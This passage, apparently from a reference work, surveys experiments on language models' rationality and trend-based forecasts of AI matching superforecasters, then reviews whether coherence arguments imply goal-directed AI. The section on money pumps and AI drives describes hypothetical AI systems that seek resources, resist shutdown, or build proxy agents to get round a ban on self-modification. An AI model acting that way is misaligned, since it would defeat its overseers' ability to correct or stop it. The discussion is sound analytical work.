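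Geometrically, the probabilities that a mixture of rankings can produce form a convex region centered on 50% for every pair. Cycles in opposite directions lie outside the region on opposite sides, so their average tends to fall inside it. The probabilities that fit a *single* ranking don't form a convex region, so averaging can also create a cycle, as in the earlier example of a person who switches between A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

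Averaging over both orders also hides position bias. Suppose a model picks X as the worse of two wrongs, X and Y, 99% of the time when X comes first and 3% of the time when X comes second. The average is 51%, so X ranks as worse than Y, even though position decided nearly every choice.

An averaged ranking can still usefully summarize a model's weak tendencies. Physical harm was first or second in 28 of the 36 individual rankings, so its place at the top of the averages isn't due to chance. But someone who asks about a dilemma gets a single answer, and the average doesn't show how consistent that answer is with the ones the model gives other people.

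### Orderly choices between investments

Models are much more consistent in financial choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose, without reasoning first, between investments that differed in expected return and in risk, measured by standard deviation. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C as well. Eleven models did so in 96% to 100% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 86% and had cyclic preferences in the rest. Choosing at random would give 50%.

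*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) had found only 11 clear violations of transitivity in ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. These older models chose between gambles from human experiments, including Tversky's.

Financial choices may be easy to keep consistent because a simple formula can score each option separately. Buchanan and Foster found that the following one described the models' choices fairly well:

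Score = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, a safe investment might have a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and a risky one 18% and 50%. With a β of 0.004, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B, the safe investment scores 4.5 and the risky one 6.7. With a β of 0.011, the estimate for Ministral 3 8B, the scores are 3.6 and −13.1. If each model followed its formula, Gemma would choose the risky investment and Ministral the safe one, but neither would have circular preferences. Moral wrongs, unlike investments, don't come with numbers to put into such a formula.

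The same models did badly on other tests of rational choice. When both investments were identical, nine of the 12 nearly always chose the one in the same position. This doesn't harm the user in itself. But the models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third investment that was worse than both of the originals. On the scale used, 1 means the odds didn't change, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three, for example from even to three to one. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, and four scored below 0.35.

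The preferences looked so transitive partly because the researchers removed position bias before testing for transitivity. They showed every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two log odds of picking the first option. Suppose being first adds 3 to an investment's log odds of being picked, and being the better investment adds 0.5. The model then picks the better investment 97% of the time when it comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. The correction recovers the 0.5, which is a real preference, but a user who asks only once will mostly get whichever investment came first.

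### How models compare with people

An early comparison of models with people used the kind of budget test that Choi and colleagues gave to Dutch adults. Suppose someone has $100 to spend on shares in two accounts, X and Y. When X shares cost $1 and Y shares cost $2, they buy 20 of X and 40 of Y. When the prices are reversed, they buy 40 of X and 20 of Y. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $80, so the two choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to 80% of their original size, which gives a score of 0.8.

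In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more rational than people in several kinds of individual decisions, and that its choices varied less. That model is now several generations old, and the people weren't experts. Still, the result shows that models could beat ordinary people on this kind of test before developers trained them to reason.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked whether newer models move toward the rational answer or the human one. They used classic questions on which most people's answers violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In one, people receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions,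 the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

Newer and larger models gave more human answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences, while more data and computing power helped them get the statistical questions right. The evidence for the trend in preferences is weak because there were only six questions, and Haiku and Opus differed by one answer.

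Reasoning models seem to have broken that pattern. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 newer models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles, then compared their answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the gamble with the highest average payoff. Among the leading models, the answers of those trained to reason had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people.

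These figures exaggerate how irrational people are. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic ones where people are known to break this rule. People can also avoid risk and still be consistent, so the correlations reflect attitudes to risk more than coherence.

The same study measured how much choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described them as losses instead of gains. Reasoning models' choices hardly changed, while conversational models' choices changed a lot. People were closer to the reasoning models. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for math behaved like a reasoning model, while the ordinary version behaved like a conversational one.

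However, the human figures for consistency come from the whole group. Ge and colleagues recorded the share of people who chose each gamble and how much that share changed. If swapping the order led 30 people to switch from the first gamble to the second and another 30 to switch the other way, the share wouldn't change. The same averaging problem may therefore make people look more consistent than they are. To find out whether reasoning models are more consistent than a typical person, let alone an expert, researchers would have to show each person both versions and count how often they switched.

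## How far can the trends be used to date the crossing point?

Extrapolating trends gave roughly the right date for when AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it failed badly on FutureEval. Most other tests of rationality lack either a steady trend to extrapolate or an expert score to compare it with.

### Computing a crossing date

A simple projection needs only the gap between the best AI system and the experts, and the rate at which AI is improving:

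Crossing date = date of the latest score + gap / improvement per year

In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026), Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated when LLMs would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117. A preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, an improvement of 0.015. Superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. At that rate, LLMs would close the gap in 1.13 years, or nearly 14 months, from October 2025, which gives a crossing date of November 2026. The 95% interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027.

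Small changes in AI's rate of improvement or in its gap with human experts move the crossing date a lot. If AI improved by 0.010 a year instead of 0.015, the crossing would come in mid-2027. An error of 0.005 in the gap would shift the date by four months.

Two reasonable starting points can also give dates six months apart from the same data. In the October 2025 projection by Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 and the yearly improvement was 0.016, so the gap would take 15 months to close. Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026. The published date was November 2026, presumably because it came from a line fitted to several models and GPT-4.5 was better than that line.

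### How the projections turned out

| | Overall | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected in October 2025 | November 2026 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| Projected in January 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| What happened | No detectable gap by July 2026 | AI level in May 2026 | First AI system ahead on June 29, 2026 |

The overall dates are later than the dates for either half of the questions because different models led on each half. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. The overall score is the average of the two halves, so a single system has to do well on both to match the superforecasters overall.

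The projections did well, though it's hard to say exactly how well. The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity in July, four months before the projected date, but it used "parity" to mean that the remaining gap was too small to detect, which is easier to achieve than drawing level. The leaderboard also lags behind the systems it ranks, because a new entry has to wait 50 days. Cassi's system took the lead on market questions on June 29, exactly 50 days after the May 10 date in its name, so it was probably already good enough in May.

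The intervals were also so wide that a miss would have been surprising. The October 2025 interval for market questions ran from March 2025 to December 2028. Its first seven months had already passed, so the data couldn't rule out that AI had already caught up. Still, the trend line was far more useful than some expert opinion. Bastani and colleagues mention that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

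Extending these lines requires AI and superforecaster scores from the same day, because a score can change even when the forecasts don't. The gap between the best AI score and the superforecasters' score narrowed from 0.020 in October 2025 to 0.017 in January 2026. The AI score rose from 0.101 to 0.102 (lower is better), while the superforecasters' score rose from 0.081 to 0.085 on unchanged forecasts.

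### What people predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In February 2026, it published their answers on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that. Many of those who gave early dates argued that an AI win wouldn't mean much, because the human score was from 2024, many questions rewarded access to data, and AI developers got many attempts. One wrote that, with enough attempts, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Another expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard"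 for AI.

Good Judgment is right that an early date can reflect a low opinion of the test rather than a high opinion of AI. But this makes the late dates harder to explain, because respondents who thought the benchmark favored AI had an extra reason to expect an early win. The institute had also published its projection of November 2026 only a month before the survey. AI hasn't clearly beaten the superforecasters yet, so the panel's question may still be open. But the gap was undetectable five months after the survey, so 2033 looks far too late and 2028 probably does too.

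### Forecasters' record on AI progress

People often underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from roughly the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

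Todd's forecasts were mostly higher than other people's but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

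The largest error concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September.

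A single surprise of this kind proves little, since about one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. Many misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't independent. When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about math, coding and revenue all turn out too low, so a dozen misses may reflect only one or two separate mistakes. Superforecasters also aren't generally worse than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about as well as domain experts on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar risks.

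Some forecasters of AI progress have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked predictions about the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
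| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters already expected rapid progress and had to look only one year ahead. Todd attributes the earlier errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

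This record is a reason to doubt a crossing date that assumes progress is about to slow, unless there is a specific cause, such as a limit on the score. It doesn't show that any particular trend line is reliable.

### A straight line that failed

Extrapolating FutureEval's early scores would have given a very inaccurate forecast. Over the first four seasons, the bot team's score against the professionals fell from −11.3 to −20.03. The best-fitting straight line through the four scores falls by 3.5 points per quarter, so the bots seemed to be losing ground. Extending that line three quarters past the last of these scores, to spring 2026, gives about −30, but the actual score was −1.25.

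Noise doesn't explain the miss. Given the published margins of error, the slope could have been anywhere from about −8 to +1 points per quarter, and the line's prediction for spring anywhere from about −50 to −11, but the result was well above that range. Metaculus notes that the bots' true level might have been about −15 in all four seasons, but a no-trend forecast of −15 for spring would still have been wrong by nearly 14 points.

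A trend line based on other Metaculus data also rose too slowly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus' analyses, tracks individual models given a simple prompt. The leading models were 16 points behind the professionals and improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would close the gap in about 18 months, which put the projected crossing in June 2027. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten adjusted this line to account for specialized forecasting software. The adjustment put the best systems five points behind, and Astral Codex Ten expected parity in about six months.

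The spring results, published in September, showed that the professional team's lead over the bot team between January and April was already too small to distinguish from chance. But the projections were about individual systems, and a team of ten bots is stronger than its typical member. Individual professionals took six of the top ten places in summer, so the projected date of early 2027 could still be right for single bots.

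Estimates for ordinary models also differ. Alexander reasons that they are six months behind the specialized systems and should therefore match top humans by the end of 2026, half a year before the Metaculus line reaches that level. The prediction depends on the size of the lag, which Alexander's July article on Astral Codex Ten had put at nine months or possibly more.

### Why trend lines break

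A straight-line trend cannot continue past a score's limit. If the best AI score on ForecastBench kept falling by 0.015 a year, it would reach zero in 2032, which would require AI to predict every share price and election with certainty. Some respondents in the survey that Epoch AI examined predicted RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82. The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified came partly from people who expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, where the test would stop being useful. Progress can also look deceptively slow at the start. Todd points out that on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

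On forecasting tests, the best achievable accuracy may be close to the human level. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, AI would reach parity at some date but never pull clearly ahead. Astral Codex Ten, which disagrees with them on much else, found no decisive answer to this argument and expected the evidence to settle it by about mid-2028.

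A small lead would be hard to detect. Dominus calculates the superforecasters' advantage over the market price from only 57 resolved questions, with a margin of error of about ±0.017. AI would take more than a year to improve by that much at the rate of progress on market questions that Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025. Reducing the margin to ±0.005 would take roughly 650 questions.

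A change in the mix of questions can look like progress. On ForecastBench, the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market itself is uncertain. Even among strong forecasters, Dominus found a difference of 0.013 between the most and least favorable groups of questions, which is nearly a year's progress at the trend of 0.015 a year. A shift in the mix could move the estimated crossing date by months. The mix had a negligible effect on the superforecasters' own score, at 0.0006.

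The leaderboard also changed its scoring scale in March 2026, when it switched to the Brier Index, but the columns in its data file kept their old names. A trend line fitted to the whole file would mix the two scales and be meaningless.

The best score also improves when more systems enter, even if the new systems are no better than the existing ones. Suppose luck moves each system's score by 0.005 (one standard deviation), independently of the others. The best of ten equally good systems will on average appear 0.008 better than it is, and the best of 100 will appear 0.013 better. Going from ten entries to 100 would create about four months of apparent progress. Real entries answer many of the same questions, so their luck is partly shared and the effect is smaller.

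The human score may improve as well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A 24% reduction in the superforecasters' January 2026 score would have lowered it from 0.085 to about 0.065, widened the gap from 0.017 to 0.037, and moved the projected crossing to 2028. Superforecasters might gain less, since they already do careful research, and a score from 2024 doesn't show the effect either way.

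Elicitation, meaning the prompts and software used with a model, can affect its score more than its release date does. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that models were improving by 0.015 a year on market questions when the prompt included the market price, but by 0.036 a year without it. Even a weak model scores decently when given the price, which leaves less room for improvement. Cassi's system gained almost 0.01 from comparing its forecasts with the market price and reconsidering large disagreements, as much as eight months of progress at the January rate. On Metaculus, the best specialized software added 5 to 11 points to a model's score, equivalent to about six to 12 months of progress.

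Coherence tests are even more sensitive to the prompt, which could change GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit about tenfold. Changes that large would hide any trend between successive models unless every model gets exactly the same prompt and reasoning settings.

### Using capability instead of time

An alternative is to plot rationality scores against a general measure of AI capability instead of against date. This would be fairly easy to try with forecasting scores, because Epoch AI republishes ForecastBench results and has a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

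The advantage of predicting forecasting scores from a capability index is that the relationship can still hold if the speed of AI progress changes. Suppose each point on the index improves a forecasting score by 0.001, and AI is 0.015 behind the experts. AI then needs 15 more index points to catch up, which takes a year if the index rises by 15 points a year and six months if it rises by 30. A trend line fitted to calendar dates would not reflect the speedup until new forecasting scores came in.

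However, someone still has to predict the index to get a date, which adds a second source of error. The index also rates models, while the best forecasting systems combine several models with search software, so two systems built on the same model could have very different forecasting scores.

A capability scale would probably help less for the other tests. In the experiment where 20 models chose which questions to answer, preference cycles were linked about as strongly to release date as to a capability index. Coherence and calibration are only loosely related to capability, so plotting those data against capability instead of date can't produce a neat curve.

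### Which tests have a date

The best-supported date is for accuracy on short-term forecasting questions, where the best AI systems reached rough parity with top humans in the first half of 2026. Forecasting accuracy isn't one of the four families of rationality tests, though the Brier score used to measure it partly reflects calibration. There is no good estimate of when AI will be clearly more accurate than the best human teams, because AI may be near the limit of what anyone can predict.

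Calibration has been measured for long enough to extend a trend, but no matching expert score exists. Weather forecasters' scores can't be used because their task is too different. The trend isn't steady either. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error of the most accurate model fell from 73 points in January 2025 to 50 in August. A straight line through those two scores reaches zero in November 2026, but the most accurate model's error that month was 39. Much of this slower decline came from models getting more answers right.

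The consistency of models' probabilities shows no clear trend over time. Of the 15 models tested on stock returns, one of the older ones was the most consistent, so a line fitted to release dates could easily show consistency falling. Experts haven't taken the test, but a rough comparison with general practitioners suggests that some models may already be more consistent than doctors. If so, the crossing has already happened, at an unknown date.

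On Bayesian updating problems that supply all the numbers, models passed the typical physician and superforecaster no later than 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from that year, could solve much harder problems than the ones most of those experts got wrong. When models have to estimate the numbers themselves, there is no consistent trend to extrapolate. Larger models looked better on one measure of consistency and worse on another, and the only direct comparison with clinicians used AI from 2023.

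Preference cycles become rarer as models become more capable, at least when models choose between questions to answer. But the trend was much weaker for work tasks after the researchers removed models with strong position bias, and the larger GPT-5.4 had less consistent values than GPT-5.4 Mini. There is also no expert cycle rate for the same choices, so even a smooth trend couldn't be used to date a crossing point.

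## Does consistency imply that an agent pursues goals?

Consistency alone doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals. An agent with fully consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing something, but that something can be trivial, such as making exactly the movements it happens to make. Consistent probabilities imply even less, because an agent can have them without preferring any outcome to any other.

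A system is goal-directed to the degree that it uses its abilities to bring about particular outcomes even as circumstances change. Several writers on AI safety have argued that capable AI systems will become goal-directed because inconsistency puts a system at a disadvantage. If they are right, the test scores in the earlier sections might also measure how strongly models pursue goals.

### The expected-utility theorem

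A bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs £4 if it lands tails is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3 on average. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses this bet to introduce expected utility, which replaces the pounds with utilities, numbers that represent how much an agent wants each outcome:

Expected utility of an act = Σ (probability of each state × utility of the act's outcome in that state)

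John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms about lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is exactly indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
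| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C beats B when the risk of C is small enough, and loses to B when the risk is large enough. |

The utilities come from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers $5 million to $1 million, and $1 million to nothing. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1. If the agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and an 80% chance of $5 million, the utility of $1 million is 0.8. If the agent satisfies the axioms, it will choose $1 million for certain over a 70% chance of $5 million, and utilities found this way will fit all its other choices.

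People often break the independence axiom. Most prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning halved. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less, so no utility function fits both choices.

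### From money pumps to predictions about AI

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are supposed to explain this. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) constructs one for the choices just described. A switch sets the prize to either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and a coin toss decides whether the player gets that prize or nothing. Before the toss, the player faces a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch from the first to the second. If the player wins the toss, the first setting now gives $1 million for certain, so the player pays another penny to switch back and ends up with the original setting and two cents less.

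Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning some other strategy would have done strictly better. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible also follows one if they buy a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life but reject a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spare. When no such swap is left, the administrator's spending fits a single price per life, perhaps $500,000, apart from complications with very large purchases. This is true even if the administrator has never thought of a price and would find the idea offensive.

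In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines, arguing that self-improving AI systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and come close to rational economic behavior. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement. Omohundro's *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) argues that if designers tried to prevent self-improvement by giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, the system could build proxy agents to do what it can't do itself.

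Yudkowsky concludes more cautiously that if people can't see inconsistencies in an advanced AI's behavior, expected utility is the obvious default for describing how it will look to them. The AI might still be inconsistent in ways too complicated for people to notice. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs.

Bales breaks the argument into three premises:

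- Anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms.
- Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
- Knowing that an AI acts like an expected-utility maximizer helps us predict what it will do.

The conclusion worries people because money, power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable maximizer might seek them and resist shutdown. But both Omohundro and Yudkowsky start with agents that already want something. Omohundro's argument is about "goal-seeking systems", and Yudkowsky says logic alone can't prove the administrator must want to save lives. Their arguments are much better at showing how an agent with goals should behave than at showing that an agent will have goals.

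### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the last premise in 2018 by arguing that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot might twitch whenever a random number generator activates its motors. If it can either twitch or stay still in each of three seconds, there are eight possible histories. If it twitches, stays still, and twitches again, it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to this history and 0 to the other seven. We could write a similar function for any of the other histories.

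The construction also works for a robot that reacts to its surroundings:

U(history, action) = 1 if the robot's program would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

Over a fixed number of steps, the robot's program receives a utility of 1 at every step, and any other behavior would receive less in total. The robot therefore counts as an expected-utility maximizer, but it has no goals in any ordinary sense.

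AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the objection that if every sequence of behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility, then knowing that something is a maximizer doesn't help us predict what it will do. It gives the example of an airline that boasts that it money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly out and paid again to fly home. The passenger ended up back where they started with less money, but they got a trip they wanted.

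Safety depends on which utility function describes the agent. Suppose a robot has twitched once a second for an hour. Its behavior fits a utility function that rewards doing whatever its program dictates, but also one that rewards the total number of twitches in its lifetime. A capable robot that maximized the second function would look for a charger when its battery ran low, and might stop someone from switching it off. A robot described by the first might keep twitching until the battery died. Both would get the same consistency score for that hour, and a tester could tell them apart only by changing the circumstances.

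### What may a utility function depend on?

The natural reply to Shah is to restrict what counts as an outcome, but the right restriction is hard to find. The airline passenger looks irrational if utility can depend only on the state of the world at one moment. But if utility can depend on the whole history, nobody looks irrational, since even the job seeker from the first section, who paid $300 to end up with the original offer, might enjoy swapping contracts.

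In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Gustafsson proposes a rule between these extremes, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. It can be rational to want a vacation, so being home after a vacation is a different outcome from never having left. But Gustafsson argues that once you have paid a fee, it is irrational to care whether you could have had the same job without paying it. The job seeker therefore can't escape the charge of irrationality by redescribing the outcome.

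This rule is reasonable for judging people but less useful for predicting machines, because it relies on a view about what it makes sense to care about, and an AI might care about other things. The twitching robot could exist even if it is irrational by this standard.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives a different reply. It accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it leaves out a connection, which is that if modeling a system as a maximizer is *useful*, the system's behavior will tend to look goal-directed. One measure of usefulness is how much the model shortens a description of the behavior. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 outcomes, so a full list of an agent's choices between pairs has 4,950 entries. If the choices are consistent, 100 utilities can replace the list, and if the agent also satisfies the other axioms, the same numbers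 predict its choices between any lotteries over those outcomes. The random robot's utility function doesn't shorten the description, since it has to list every twitch.

But a short description isn't enough evidence of a goal either. "Always pick the option listed first" is very short and predicts some language models' choices rather well, as the evidence on position bias showed, but a model that follows this rule isn't trying to bring anything about. A short description is evidence of a goal only if it describes outcomes and still predicts the agent's choices when the route to those outcomes changes.

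### Can an agent break the axioms safely?

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first premise. People often cite a group of theorems as proof that any agent must either act as an expected-utility maximizer or pursue dominated strategies. Thornley, a philosopher, examined the theorems and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but does not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments address exploitation but constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, addresses dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

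Thornley doubts the completeness axiom, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot as soon as it gains a dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness can seem trivial because an agent that has to choose will always choose something, even if it has a preferential gap.

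A gap in preferences seems to leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent owns the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may trade the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may then trade back, losing a dollar for nothing.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, it refuses to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because that is worse than the egg it turned down. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

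Thornley proves that the policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take A now or wait and choose between B and C. It would take A if B and C were both worse, so if it waits, at least one of them is not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose C. That choice can't go against its preferences, because if it preferred B to C, then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, and the agent wouldn't have waited.

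### Foresight and the past

Cyclic preferences are harder to protect from money pumps. Gustafsson concedes that the usual money pump fails against an agent that looks ahead, because it will refuse a trade that leads to a loss, and therefore offers a version that works even when the agent knows the whole plan. The job seeker preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose this person holds offer A and receives up to three proposals, and accepting any one ends the process.

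| Proposal | If accepted | If refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $100 and keep A | Hear proposal 2 |
| 2 | Take B | Hear proposal 3 |
| 3 | Take C | Keep A for free |

The job seeker can work backward from the last proposal. At proposal 3, they would take C, because they prefer it to A. So the choice at proposal 2 is between B and C, and they would take B. The choice at proposal 1 is then between B and paying $100 to keep A. They prefer A to B even after the fee, so their foresight leads them to pay $100 for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of proposals, an agent could pay more than $1 million.

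These arguments assume that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. Thornley's policy violates this assumption because it depends on what the agent has already turned down. Gustafsson defends the assumption against those who favor making a plan and sticking to it. But the agent with a preferential gap can follow its policy without acting against its preferences, whereas the job seeker could keep A without paying only by turning down C at the last step, despite preferring C. A capable agent with incomplete preferences seems much easier to build than one with cyclic preferences.

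In a comment on Thornley's essay, Shah replied that theorems about money pumps do exist and proved a short one. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves back to its starting point ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it won't move from the third back to the first unless it is paid, because otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is far less than the theorem needs, and that giving every move a price assumes completeness. They agreed on the mathematics, and that an argument for AI risk needs a separate reason to expect goals.

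Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but finds a gap in the argument for continuity. Someone who would never accept any risk of death for a larger prize will pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of death, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a little safety. Andrews notes that continuity doesn't constrain preferences over a finite set of options, so no test with a limited number of questions could detect a violation.

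### Pressure from training

The remaining premise is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales argues that developers will work hard to make AI competent, and that exploitable systems are less competent. This is convincing for gross inconsistencies. Developers who reward a robot for each parcel it delivers will probably get one that doesn't drive in circles, because circling would reduce its deliveries.

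The pressure to become consistent is weaker when the inconsistencies are small. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that even if every agent other than an expected-utility maximizer is exploitable, it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become one. A system that loses a cent a year to a cycle in its preferences has no reason to spend a dollar on fixing it, and perhaps nobody will ever offer it the trades that would exploit the cycle.

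AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* takes a middle position, in which coherence doesn't logically require goals but can still push agents toward them. This pressure applies only to agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart, which excludes the twitching robot but probably not a delivery robot. Even then, the pressure isn't always toward goals. If a household robot keeps picking up a cup and putting it back on the floor, its developers could make it consistent by teaching it to carry the cup to the sink, which would make it more goal-directed, or by teaching it to leave cups alone, which wouldn't.

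Training gives a better reason than consistency to expect an AI to pursue goals. If developers reward an AI for results, it will probably learn to bring about those results and lose habits that get in the way. This argument is plausible without any theorem, and it depends on how developers train the system, which a consistency score doesn't measure.

The resulting goals can also be narrow. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. It is far better than any person at winning and about as goal-directed as anything can be within the game, but it does nothing outside the game, such as hacking the computer or distracting its opponent. The same essay, like Thornley's, points out that an agent can avoid Dutch books by remembering its past actions, without having preferences over every possible state of the world.

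### Probabilities without preferences

Three of the four families of tests in this reference concern beliefs: calibration, consistent probabilities and Bayesian updating. The expected-utility formula needs both probabilities and utilities, and these tests measure only the probabilities.

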